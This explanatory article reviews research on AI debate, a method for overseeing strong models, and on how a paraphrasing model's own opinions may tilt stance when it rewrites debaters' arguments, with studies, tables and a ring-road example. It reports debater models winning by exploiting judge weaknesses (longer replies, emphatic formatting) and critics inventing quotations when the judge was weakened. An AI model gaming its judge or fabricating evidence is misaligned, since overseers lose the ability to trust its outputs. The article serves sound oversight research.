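# How a Paraphrasing Model's Own Opinions Can Bias an AI Debate

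## What does a rewriter do in an AI debate, and how could it favor one side?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems with more knowledge than whoever is checking them. Two AI models, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Another language model, the rewriter, can first paraphrase both sides' arguments in the same plain style so that the judge weighs their substance rather than their rhetoric. But the rewriter's own opinions and expectations may affect its paraphrases, so even an honest rewriter could help the side it already agrees with, without anyone intending it.

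### The debate protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In this version, two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

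"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge left alone might stop there. The debater for Alaska then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the debater for Bali replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know anything about passports beforehand. The judge also does not need to hear every consideration about beaches and weather, because the debaters follow a single line of argument to the point where it could settle the matter.

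The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact an opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. By watching two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and includes tasks such as working out perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns. This is only an analogy, and experiments testing the claim with real judges and models have had mixed results so far.

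Later researchers varied the set-up. Many assign the sides, so one debater has to defend the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot, which stands in for the gap in knowledge between a future AI system and its overseer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had both debaters write each round at the same time, because earlier evidence suggested that judges lean toward whoever speaks second. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model. The model solves a math problem, then criticizes the solution in a second role, and a weaker model's verdict sets the reward for both roles.

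### Why rewrite the arguments?

A debater wins by convincing the judge, and being right is only one way to do that. Researchers call winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses "judge hacking." Kenton and colleagues saw this early on. When they set no word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic too little room to explain subtle errors properly. Near 150 words, the critic also began using bold type and emphatic language. Human judges can be swayed in similar ways. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that devices such as jargon and padding, taken together, moved people's verdicts toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

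Another remedy is to let the debaters write at whatever length the subject needs, then have a rewriter remove the bold type, padding and air of authority before the judge reads the debate. The judge's instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) simply tell it to ignore style. That is easier than adding a rewriter, but it works only if the judge can notice and discount the influence of style. A judge who reads a rewrite doesn't need to do this, because it never sees the original style.

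Researchers tried to separate the merit of arguments from their delivery before AI debate existed. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) modeled the outcomes of 118 Oxford-style debates between people using both the underlying strength of each side's arguments and the language that expressed them. The model predicted the winning side 73.7 percent of the time. It separated strength from language statistically after the debates were over, whereas a rewriter would separate them by changing the text before the verdict.

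No clear origin for the rewriting step has been found in the literature on debate, though several experiments use something similar. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a procedure for rewriting two rival answers in one model's style, so that only the core of each answer differs, before a model compares them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions placing paraphrasers between an AI system's work and a human auditor, but these would be used to keep sensitive information from the auditor.

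The nearest precedent is a study of self-preference, a judge model's tendency to pick its own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer questions about long passages and then asked each model to choose between its own answer and a rival's. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. They then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but it grew. They explain that the judge picked the answer it agreed with once it could no longer choose by style. Another possible explanation is that the judge weakened the rival's answer while paraphrasing it. Only in that case would the rewriting itself be at fault. Either way, the result applies only partly to debate,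 because the rewriter here was also the judge and rewrote only one of the two answers.

Rewriting also has limits unrelated to the rewriter's opinions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a test on 72 student math answers that an AI judge had badly misgraded. After the answers were rewritten into a standard format that kept their logic, the judge still badly misgraded 88.9 percent of them. These cases were picked for their difficulty, but they suggest that when a judge cannot follow the reasoning, tidying it helps little. A faithful paraphrase of a made-up quotation is also still false, and Kenton and colleagues found that the critic routinely made up quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened.

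Style can also carry useful information. UK AISI points out that non-experts can judge how far to trust an expert from tone, confidence and crispness. A rewriter that gives hesitant and assured answers the same even tone removes those clues. In the same agenda, UK AISI mentions earlier experiments in which human debaters won by using ambiguous language. A plain rewrite would remove such ambiguity, but only because the rewriter picks one reading, and it will tend to pick the one it considers most likely.

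A rewriter's prior is what the model treats as likely or normal before it reads the argument, including its opinions on contested questions. Irving and colleagues already worried about belief bias in judges, who may rate an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. A rewriter adds a second set of beliefs, which affect the text before the judge sees it. Telling the rewriter to keep its beliefs out may not be enough. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) studied how models rewrite personal stories and found that telling them to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes in style by only about a third and left their direction the same. That finding is about style, not opinion, but it shows that a model's habits can persist when it is explicitly asked to hold them back.

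### One argument, from original to verdict

Suppose a city asks whether an extra lane on its ring road would shorten rush-hour trips. The first debater says no: "Nobody who has looked at the figures can seriously believe in this plan. The city widened the northern stretch in 2015, and by 2019 the average rush-hour trip there took two minutes longer than before." The second says yes: "It's simple common sense. The new lane adds a third to the road's capacity, and planners expect traffic to grow by a tenth."

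A good rewriter removes the sneer from the first argument and the appeal to common sense from the second, and leaves the rest unchanged. The judge reads that trips on the northern stretch took two minutes longer after the widening, and that the new lane would add more capacity than planners expect to need. If the judge finds the record of the northern stretch slightly more convincing than the forecast, the first debater wins.

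Now suppose the rewriter's prior is that wider roads carry traffic faster. A two-minute increase in trip times on the northern stretch conflicts with that prior, so the rewriter may write that trip times there "showed little improvement." This is smoothing, which means replacing an unusual claim with a more ordinary one. The new sentence isn't false, but it suggests that trip times stayed about the same, and the debate loses its most striking piece of evidence.

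The rewriter may also keep every figure but explain one side better. The second debater never said why a third and a tenth matter, but a rewriter that shares the debater's conclusion will readily add the missing step, that the road would still have room to spare. The first argument has a gap too. It doesn't explain that a wider road would make trips longer because the faster road would draw drivers from other routes and other hours until it filled up again. A rewriter that does not expect this effect will not add the explanation, so the judge gets one complete argument and one unexplained number. A judge who knows little about traffic is the least able to supply the missing explanation.

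The rewriter can frame a debate through its choice of terms, order and emphasis, and by placing the burden of proof on one side. For example, it might call the project "the improvement" throughout, write that "opponents claim" it would fail, and then state as fact that it would add a third to capacity. Both sides' facts are intact, but the supporters' claim now reads as a description of the plan, and only the opponents seem to have something to prove.

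Any of these changes could make the second debater win a debate that the first would otherwise have won. Debaters might also learn to exploit a particular rewriter's habits by writing arguments it is likely to strengthen, but the question here is what happens when they don't.

### What exactly is the tilt?

To put a size on the effect, it helps to measure how far the judge leans. Let *p* be the probability the judge gives to the first side's being right. The margin is the log-odds of *p*, that is, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is zero when the judge is evenly split, positive when the judge leans to the first side and negative when the judge leans to the second. Rewriting the arguments changes the margin, and the change has three parts:

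*change in margin = rhetoric removed + tilt + random error*

Rhetoric removed is the change that a perfect rewriter would cause by taking out every flourish and altering nothing else. This change is the purpose of rewriting, and it can be large if one debater relied on rhetoric more than the other. Random error is the part that varies between rewrites of the same debate and averages out to zero over many rewrites. The tilt is the systematic part that comes from the rewriter's prior.

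The equation assumes that nothing besides the rewriter's opinion consistently favors one side. A strict length cap, for example, would hurt the longer argument more whatever the rewriter believed, so an experiment would have to hold length equal to avoid counting that effect as part of the tilt.

Random error and tilt need separate terms because repetition affects them differently. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes a similar distinction for human judgments: a debate protocol might be safe if people made only random errors, but still fail if they are consistently wrong. Rewriting a debate ten times and averaging the judge's margins shrinks the random error but not the tilt, which all ten rewrites share.

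Only the margin between the two arguments matters, which is the first argument's strength minus the second's. An argument's strength is how far it moves the judge's log-odds toward its own side. Suppose that, without rhetoric, the case against the extra lane has strength 1.0 and the case for it has strength 0.9. In their original wording, the strengths were 1.4 and 1.0, because the first debater used more rhetoric.

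| Version the judge reads | Against the lane | For the lane | Margin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1.4 | 1.0 | +0.4 | Against |
| Rhetoric removed, nothing else changed | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 | Against |
| Rewriter also adds 0.3 to both | 1.3 | 1.2 | +0.1 | Against |
| Rewriter also adds 0.1 and 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 | For |

Adding 0.3 to both sides doesn't change the judge's confidence in either, even if the debate becomes much clearer. Adding 0.1 to the first side and 0.3 to the second reverses the result, although the judge's confidence in the first side falls only from about 52.5 percent to 47.5 percent. The rewriter improved both arguments in the second case, so someone checking each rewrite against its original for lost or damaged evidence would find no problem.

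Liu and colleagues analyzed the verdicts of their human judges with a model of the same form. In their model, the log-odds that a judge picks one side equal a baseline lean, plus a fixed amount if that side used a rhetorical device, or minus the same amount if the other side did. Equal effects on both sides would cancel in this model too.

In the last row of the table, the margin has moved by −0.5 from the original wording. Removing rhetoric accounts for −0.3 and tilt for −0.2, with random error set to zero for simplicity. Comparing verdicts before and after rewriting would show only the total, and readers could easily attribute all of it to the removal of rhetoric.

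## Do models change an argument's position when they rewrite it?

A rewriter can bias a debate only if its paraphrases change the substance of the arguments as well as the style. The most obvious such change is in stance, meaning the position a text takes on a proposition and how strongly it takes it. Experiments on essays and short arguments show that language models often change how strongly a text supports its conclusion, and occasionally reverse the conclusion. Some of these experiments found shifts toward neutrality and others toward extremes, and none used rewritten debates.

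### What happens to a finished essay?

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, in the style of a local newspaper opinion piece. An expert commented on each draft, and the students revised their work. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used five kinds of instruction, asking each model to revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it.

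The researchers turned each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and plotted the drafts on a two-dimensional map. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them much further and in roughly the same direction, into a part of the map where no student's essay lay. All three models did this, even when they were told to make minimal edits.

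The "minimal" instruction was looser than its name suggests. The model had to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which is close to what a debate rewriter would do. The grammar instruction is a better test of light editing, and without the expert's comments it led to much smaller changes. On one version of the map, GPT-5 mini's shift was 0.051 for grammar edits and 0.240 for "minimal" ones, while Gemini's was 0.039 and 0.347. On another version, adding the comments roughly tripled GPT-5 mini's shift for grammar edits, from 0.013 to 0.042. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the instruction to fix the grammar.

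An essay can move far on the map without changing the position it argues for, because embeddings depend on vocabulary and tone as well as content. A rewriter that puts every text into one house style will move every text in the same direction. The models made large changes in style. In general revisions, for instance, they cut the number of pronouns by 40 to 60 percent. Rewriting in a debate is meant to make such changes.

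Individual essays give better evidence of changed positions. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. This reversed the student's reason and turned a doubt about the whole idea into a condition for going ahead.

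Another student concluded that self-driving cars would be more of a hindrance to society than a help. When revising the essay, the student left the paragraph with this conclusion unchanged and added an explanation of what a hacker could do with such a car. GPT-5 mini's "minimal" edit replaced the conclusion with a statement that self-driving cars present serious trade-offs. Its grammar edit kept the conclusion but limited it to the near term, and recommended further testing. It also added a point supporting the student's position, that hackers could cause worse outcomes than ordinary human mistakes do. In its general edit, the model stated firmly that the harms outweigh the benefits.

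Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models pulled the essays toward support for self-driving cars. They base this on examples, not all of which shift in that direction, and they give no count of how many essays changed sides. They also found that general edits raised the use of positive words by 37 to 54 percent and of negative words by 24 to 38 percent. That is a poor result for a tool meant to remove rhetoric, but it doesn't show which side the emotional words help.

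Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using the same collection of student essays and two other collections of arguments. They asked several models to improve each argument, scored the results on 57 measures, and found that the meaning did not change. Their most detailed results come from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

Both studies' measurements can be right, because neither scored the stance of the edited self-driving essays directly. Huber and Niklaus considered whether a model's cheerful tone might turn an argument against something into an argument for it. But their measures of meaning cover emotional tone, grammar, repetition and how sentences relate to each other, so an essay could change sides without much effect on any of them. They also compared ten rewrites from each data set with the originals by hand, and found that the rewrites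 refined existing points without adding or deleting anything significant. With so few texts, they could easily have missed an occasional reversal.

Huber and Niklaus did find a large fall in the number of premises, the statements that support a claim. The self-driving essays lost between 4.9 and 8.9 premises each, depending on which of the students' three drafts the model received. Most of this fall could come from the models merging sentences, which they often did, rather than discarding evidence. The count came from a classifier that labels whole sentences, so each merge removes at least one sentence from the count. Llama 3.1 made between 5.5 and 7.8 merges per essay and deleted fewer than one sentence outright.

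A merged premise is still there, but its connection to the conclusion may be weaker. *Voice Under Revision* found that rewritten personal stories contain fewer causal connectives, such as "because," even when the prompt tells the model to preserve the writer's voice. The rewrites also replaced explicit reasoning with more abstract interpretation. Personal stories aren't arguments, and nobody has shown that the same loss occurs in debates. If it does, a paraphrase could keep an argument's stance and all its facts while making it harder for the judge to see why the facts matter.

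Some of the changes in *CLEAR* could favor one debater even if the rewriter had no opinion. The models shortened the longer essays but lengthened the very short arguments by about 40 percent on average, so a rewriter might pad a thin case while compressing a detailed one. When an original cited sources, Llama 3.1 sometimes invented more, which would help only a debater who had already cited some. The models were told to improve the arguments, which probably encouraged such additions. Two reviewers who did not know which version was which preferred the rewritten text 79 percent of the time. A debate rewriter should not improve arguments unless the changes are sure to help both sides equally.

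### From a stance to an argument and back

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied rhetoric and human judges, measured stance on a five-point scale: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree and disagree strongly. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax," and one of the five stances. The model wrote an argument of at most 100 words that expressed the stance without naming it. In a separate call, the same model read the argument and picked the stance it seemed to express. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 debate propositions.

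The results for one proposition form a transition matrix, a table with five rows for the stances the model received as a writer and five columns for the stances it picked as a reader. The entry *T*ᵢⱼ is the probability that an argument written from stance *i* comes back as stance *j*, so each row adds up to 1. If every stance survived, the matrix would have 1s along the diagonal from top left to bottom right and 0s everywhere else. The stance preservation rate is the average of the five diagonal entries, averaged again over all the propositions:

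*stance preservation rate = (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) / 5*

A reader that picked at random would score 0.2, and perfect preservation would score 1.

When GPT-5.4 rewrote arguments labeled "agree," only 14.7 percent came back as "agree." Another 77.7 percent came back as "agree strongly," and 7.6 percent came back as "disagree" or "disagree strongly." Of the arguments labeled "disagree," 86.3 percent came back as "disagree strongly." Liu, Bien and colleagues call this shift from a moderate position to the extreme on the same side polarization. It was the most common kind of drift in seven of the nine models they tested. In the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 3n, reversals were slightly more common.

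The table gives the preservation rate for each model and its success with each starting stance.

| Model | Overall rate | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.962 | 0.599 | 0.800 | 0.168 | 0.903 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.683 | 0.954 | 0.505 | 0.851 | 0.161 | 0.942 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.673 | 0.857 | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
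| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.996 | 0.147 | 0.703 | 0.136 | 0.982 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.570 | 0.933 | 0.108 | 0.717 | 0.310 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3 A3B | 0.545 | 0.939 | 0.268 | 0.402 | 0.441 | 0.677 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.348 | 0.920 | 0.114 | 0.617 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.514 | 0.368 | 0.768 | 0.442 | 0.104 | 0.887 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.438 | 0.621 | 0.484 | 0.313 | 0.244 | 0.527 |
| GPT-5.4 with self-checking and more reasoning | 0.775 | 0.961 | 0.722 | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.918 |

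With the standard prompts, no model's overall rate exceeded 0.7. That rate weights all five stances equally, but debaters usually argue for one answer without reservation, so the two strong stances matter most. GPT-5.4 averages 0.989 on those stances but only 0.14 on careful, qualified claims. Honest debaters may often need to make qualified claims on hard questions, so the lower figure is also relevant.

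In a debate, preserving one side's positions more often than the other's would matter more than a low overall rate. GPT-4.1 preserved "agree" 60 percent of the time but "disagree" only 17 percent, because it turned most mild disagreement into strong disagreement. Llama 4 Maverick turned 34 percent of the arguments written to disagree strongly into agreement. The wording of the propositions may explain part of this. Liu, Bien and colleagues noticed that models sometimes mishandled negation, and that reversals and other errors often occurred when a proposition contained a word such as "ban."

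They also tested several remedies on GPT-4o mini, which had a rate of 0.570 with the standard prompts. The rate stayed between 0.559 and 0.586 when they shuffled the answer options, gave worked examples, had the reader choose a stance before choosing its letter, or told the model to check its own work.

Self-checking helped GPT-5.4 more. Its rate rose from 0.593 to 0.613 when the prompts told it to compare its output with the stance and correct any mismatch. Telling it to do this as an impartial reviewer raised the rate to 0.637, and allowing it more reasoning raised the rate to 0.775. The gains came from the moderate stances, while the model preserved the neutral stance and the two strong ones somewhat less often than before. Self-checking without the extra reasoning also raised reversals of "agree" from 7.6 to 25.2 percent, but they fell to 1.0 percent once the model had more time to reason.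 Someone who adds a self-check to a debate rewriter would therefore need to test it on each kind of stance, because the average can improve even when reversals become more common.

All these figures combine errors in writing with errors in reading. To separate them, Liu, Bien and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned," 20 for each starting stance. Most readers read each of the 20 arguments meant to express mild disagreement as mild disagreement, while GPT-5.4 read them all as strong disagreement, so the drift came entirely from the model's reading. For mild agreement, the error was in the writing. GPT-5.4 argued against abandoning AI in all 20 arguments, typically by recommending careful regulation instead. It didn't make this error when told to agree strongly. Results on one proposition can't show whether the model's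 own view of AI played any part.

Individual readers agreed with the majority of the nine 74 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 47 percent of the time. Much of the apparent polarization may therefore come from the measurement, which is also a concern for anyone who uses a model to audit a rewriter. In an actual debate, a judge that mistakes mild disagreement for strong disagreement would make the same mistake with the original arguments, so this error does not count toward the tilt caused by rewriting.

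The writing task in *Stance Drift* also differs from rewriting. A debate rewriter can carry over the debater's own reasons and qualifications, but the model in this study received only a label for the stance and had to invent the reasons itself. It also could not name the stance, and a 100-word case for agreeing may differ little from one for agreeing strongly. The study shows that models have trouble expressing and recognizing degrees of commitment, but its rates don't estimate how often a paraphrase would change an argument's degree of commitment.

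### Why do some studies find neutrality and others extremes?

One reason is that the models had different tasks. When nobody gives a model a position, it tends to choose a milder one than a person would. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays that people wrote for *New York Times* debates with essays that five models wrote from the debate question alone. On the 97 questions with two clear sides, 76.1 percent of the human essays took a strong stance, against 63.4 percent of the models' essays. Fully neutral or noncommittal essays were only slightly more common among the models, at 9.4 percent against 7.2, so the main difference was how firmly the essays defended a side. A model assigned the stance labels and matched a human annotator on 70 percent of a sample of 20 essays, so small differences between the groups deserve little weight.

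Abdulhai and colleagues found a larger movement toward neutrality in a separate experiment, in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no AI help, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Essays by heavy users, who had the model generate at least about 40 percent of the text, were 68.9 percent more likely to be neutral than essays written without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30 percent of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would be.

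The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. For one of the neutral essays that the researchers reproduce, the user had asked for an introduction with the thesis that money is necessary up to a point but cannot bring true happiness, so the middle position came from the user. Whatever the cause, most of these essays provide little evidence about paraphrasing, because the model was composing text rather than rewriting someone's finished argument.

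In *Stance Drift*, by contrast, the model was told to take a side. A model arguing for a proposition in 100 words will naturally list the best reasons for it, so the result can look like strong agreement even if the label called for mild agreement. Instructions matter in a similar way when a model rewrites an argument. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) has models revise messages from online discussions, and it distinguishes plain paraphrases from revisions that add better explanations or extra arguments. A prompt that asks for a "clearer" version of an argument could easily produce such additions when the prompt's author wanted only a paraphrase.

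The studies also define neutrality differently. In the essays about money, a neutral text takes neither side, while in *CLEAR* it has a flat emotional tone. Llama 3.1 made 335 texts noticeably more negative in tone and 211 more positive, and changed the tone of 203 only a little. Because the originals were slightly positive on average, the rewrites ended up closer to neutral. But an essay can become less positive in tone and still argue just as firmly for its conclusion. The three categories that Abdulhai and colleagues used for the essays about money (for, against and neutral) don't capture a shift from a mild stance to a strong one on the same side, which was the largest kind of drift for most of the models in *Stance Drift*.

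The same shift in position can make some essays more neutral and others more extreme. Suppose a rewriter moves every essay half a point toward support on a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to +2 (strong support). An essay at −1 moves to −0.5 and looks more moderate, while one at +1 moves to +1.5 and looks more extreme. Some of the edits to the self-driving essays fit this pattern. The skeptical student's verdict became a statement about trade-offs, and GPT-5 mini removed the list of opponents' arguments from another student's introduction, which favored the cars. But a few published examples are not enough to establish the pattern, and the firm general edit of the skeptical essay does not fit it.

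Such a one-sided shift is more dangerous in a debate than one that moves both sides equally toward the middle or the extremes. If a rewriter's hedging halved the strengths of the two ring-road arguments, from 1.0 and 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.45, the judge would be less sure, but the first side would still win. If the rewriter doubled both strengths, the same side would win by more. A study that averages changes in how firmly essays argue across both sides can miss a one-sided shift completely.

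Of these experiments, the editing of student essays is the most similar to rewriting a debate, because the models worked on complete arguments by other writers and one instruction simply asked for a rewrite of similar length. However, distances on a map of embeddings cannot distinguish a change in position from a change in style. *Stance Drift* has a much clearer measure but starts from a label, while *CLEAR* starts from complete arguments but asks the model to improve them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) is closer to a debate rewrite than any of these. In one of its tasks, models rewrite short posts that people wrote for or against a topic, and the researchers compare the opinion in each post before and after. This comparison can show whether the models push both sides in the same direction.

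## Does the change follow the model's own opinions?

If a model's edits follow its opinions, we could predict which side it is likely to help by asking for its opinion on the question. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested this directly in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They found that models from several companies push human-written posts in similar directions, but these directions match the models' stated opinions only loosely.

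### How the experiment worked

The researchers used two collections of texts, one of single-sentence arguments from the web and one of short Twitter posts. People had already labeled each text's stance. The texts cover 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, the death penalty, nuclear energy, feminism, atheism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The researchers had nine models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI turn the arguments into posts and improve the existing posts. A standing instruction told the models to make each post clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning. The request had three wordings, one of which asked for a "more engaging" post. Each model answered each wording five times, producing 15 rewrites of every text per model.

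Five classifiers then scored the stance of each original and each rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Each classifier turns a text into an embedding and compares it with the average embedding of the human texts in favor and the average embedding of those against. The closer the text is to the "in favor" average relative to the "against" average, the higher its score. The final score is a weighted average of the five classifiers' scores, with more weight on the more accurate classifiers.

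The bias of a rewrite is its score *y* minus the original's score *x*. A positive bias weakens a post against the topic and strengthens a post in favor of it, so in a debate both changes would help the side in favor.

Fifteen rewrites of one post resemble each other, so treating them as separate observations would make the results look too certain. The researchers therefore fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates several influences at once:

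*bias = average bias + effect of the original's side + effect of the particular post + effect of the prompt's wording + random error*

The average bias measures how far a model pushes posts on a topic toward "in favor" after the regression accounts for odd posts and odd prompts. The researchers called a bias significant if its 95 percent credible interval excluded zero. Under the regression, this interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value.

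### Which way did the models push?

Google's Gemma 3 12B showed a significant bias on every topic. In the Twitter collection, it shifted posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B behaved similarly, while Qwen3 8B showed a significant bias only on feminism. One Twitter user wrote that wanting a better world for everyone apparently "makes me ugly," and added a feminist hashtag. Llama 3.1 8B replaced the sarcasm with a statement of pride in speaking up for equality, and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965.

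The researchers measured a model's own opinion by having it complete a statement about the topic beginning with "I believe that" and scoring the result with the same classifiers. Across five models and six topics, the correlation between stated opinion and average bias was 0.41. Atheism was the clearest exception, because the models' statements favored it but their edits shifted posts against it.

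The researchers also deliberately changed Gemma's opinions by adding a sentence to its instructions that gave it a political outlook. They tested six outlooks, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and compared the results with those from the original instructions. As the outlook became more liberal, the bias toward Clinton rose and the bias toward Trump fell. The bias in favor of abortion weakened under conservative instructions and eventually reversed.

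### How much does a correlation of 0.41 show?

Stated opinion accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in bias, a figure obtained by squaring the correlation. This estimate is uncertain. If the 30 combinations of model and topic were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.06 to 0.67. But the models behave so much alike that the data are closer to six independent observations, one per topic. With six observations, the interval would run from about −0.60 to 0.92, which includes zero, meaning there may be no link.

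The same classifiers also scored both the model's stated support and its editing bias. If they tend to label fluent model prose about feminism as feminist, they will overstate both, and that error alone could produce a positive correlation.

Another possible cause is a habit of making posts more upbeat. Gemma pushed posts toward both Clinton and Trump, which enthusiasm explains more easily than partisan opinion does. The same habit could explain the exception on atheism. The published examples of posts "against atheism" are mostly expressions of Christian faith, and a warmer tone makes them more devout. The models also pushed posts toward opposing the death penalty, which is the kinder-sounding side. The general evidence for such a habit is mixed. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models' edits add positive words, while Huber and Niklaus found that improved arguments mostly move toward a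 neutral tone. A debate rewriter that has to write plainly would be less prone to this habit than a model that has to make a post engaging.

The original texts may also differ in how hard they are to paraphrase faithfully. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI summaries weakened some partisan stances more than others. The researchers read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries and traced part of the difference to the articles themselves, because praise for a party was generally easier to neutralize than criticism. Similarly, people who oppose feminism on Twitter may write in a style that is harder to polish without changing the message, regardless of the model's opinion of feminism.

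The test with political instructions avoids most of these problems because it changed only the outlook assigned to the model and kept the posts, model and classifiers the same. It shows that an assigned outlook can bias a model's edits even when the model is told to preserve meaning. But Gemma may have taken "You support liberal views" as a hint to slant the posts, a hint it wouldn't get from an opinion learned in training.

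*IssueBench* (2025) supports the link with a different task and a larger set of issues. Models wrote texts about 212 political issues, using 1,000 prompt templates per issue. The more often GPT-4o mini wrote purely favorable texts about an issue under a neutral prompt, the less often it wrote purely critical ones when told to be negative (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). Some of the issues, such as domestic violence, are hardly contested and probably strengthen that correlation. The models were also writing new texts, so the result shows that their opinions persist despite instructions, not that those opinions alter a finished argument.

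### What about rewrites that changed sides?

The main analysis excludes every rewrite whose score crossed 0.5, because Tsirtsis and colleagues reasoned that users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their views. In a debate, nobody would discard such a rewrite without first comparing it with the original, so the excluded cases matter more here than on social media.

The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed stance in each direction for four of the nine models. The first number in each cell is for changes from "in favor" to "against," and the second is for changes from "against" to "in favor." The gun control and death penalty rows come from the web arguments, and the others come from the Twitter posts.

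| Topic | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 / 60.8 | 1.2 / 51.7 | 1.3 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 / 56.7 | 1.5 / 47.3 | 3.3 / 21.5 | 0.6 / 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 / 31.6 | 1.7 / 28.1 | 2.0 / 18.0 | 0.6 / 20.8 |
| Abortion | 1.7 / 16.6 | 2.7 / 16.4 | 3.2 / 6.9 | 0.9 / 5.6 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 / 7.7 | 10.3 / 8.8 | 4.1 / 5.0 | 2.7 / 3.6 |
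| Atheism | 19.3 / 1.3 | 17.3 / 1.9 | 4.9 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 3.6 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 / 0.3 | 21.1 / 1.5 | 17.0 / 1.0 | 11.2 / 1.6 |

Most crossings go in the direction of the bias that the main analysis found, and including them did not change the researchers' conclusions about direction. Including them does affect the apparent size of the bias, because excluding them keeps every opposing post at or below 0.5. Qwen3 8B looks almost unbiased in the main analysis, yet it moved 30 percent of its rewrites of anti-feminist posts across the line and only 1.3 percent in the other direction. GPT-5.6 Luna crossed less often than the other three models on most topics, and its few crossings on atheism went mostly toward atheism, so that exception does not hold for every model.

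Some of these reversals are real. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a post that cheered a woman on with a hashtag calling abortion murder, and tagged its version "#ProChoice." Ministral 3 8B rewrote a sarcastic post about cracking ice, whose hashtag called climate change a hoax, as a sincere warning about Arctic ice. Ministral may have missed the sarcasm, but a prior that people worry about the climate would make a literal reading more likely, so it could have contributed to the error.

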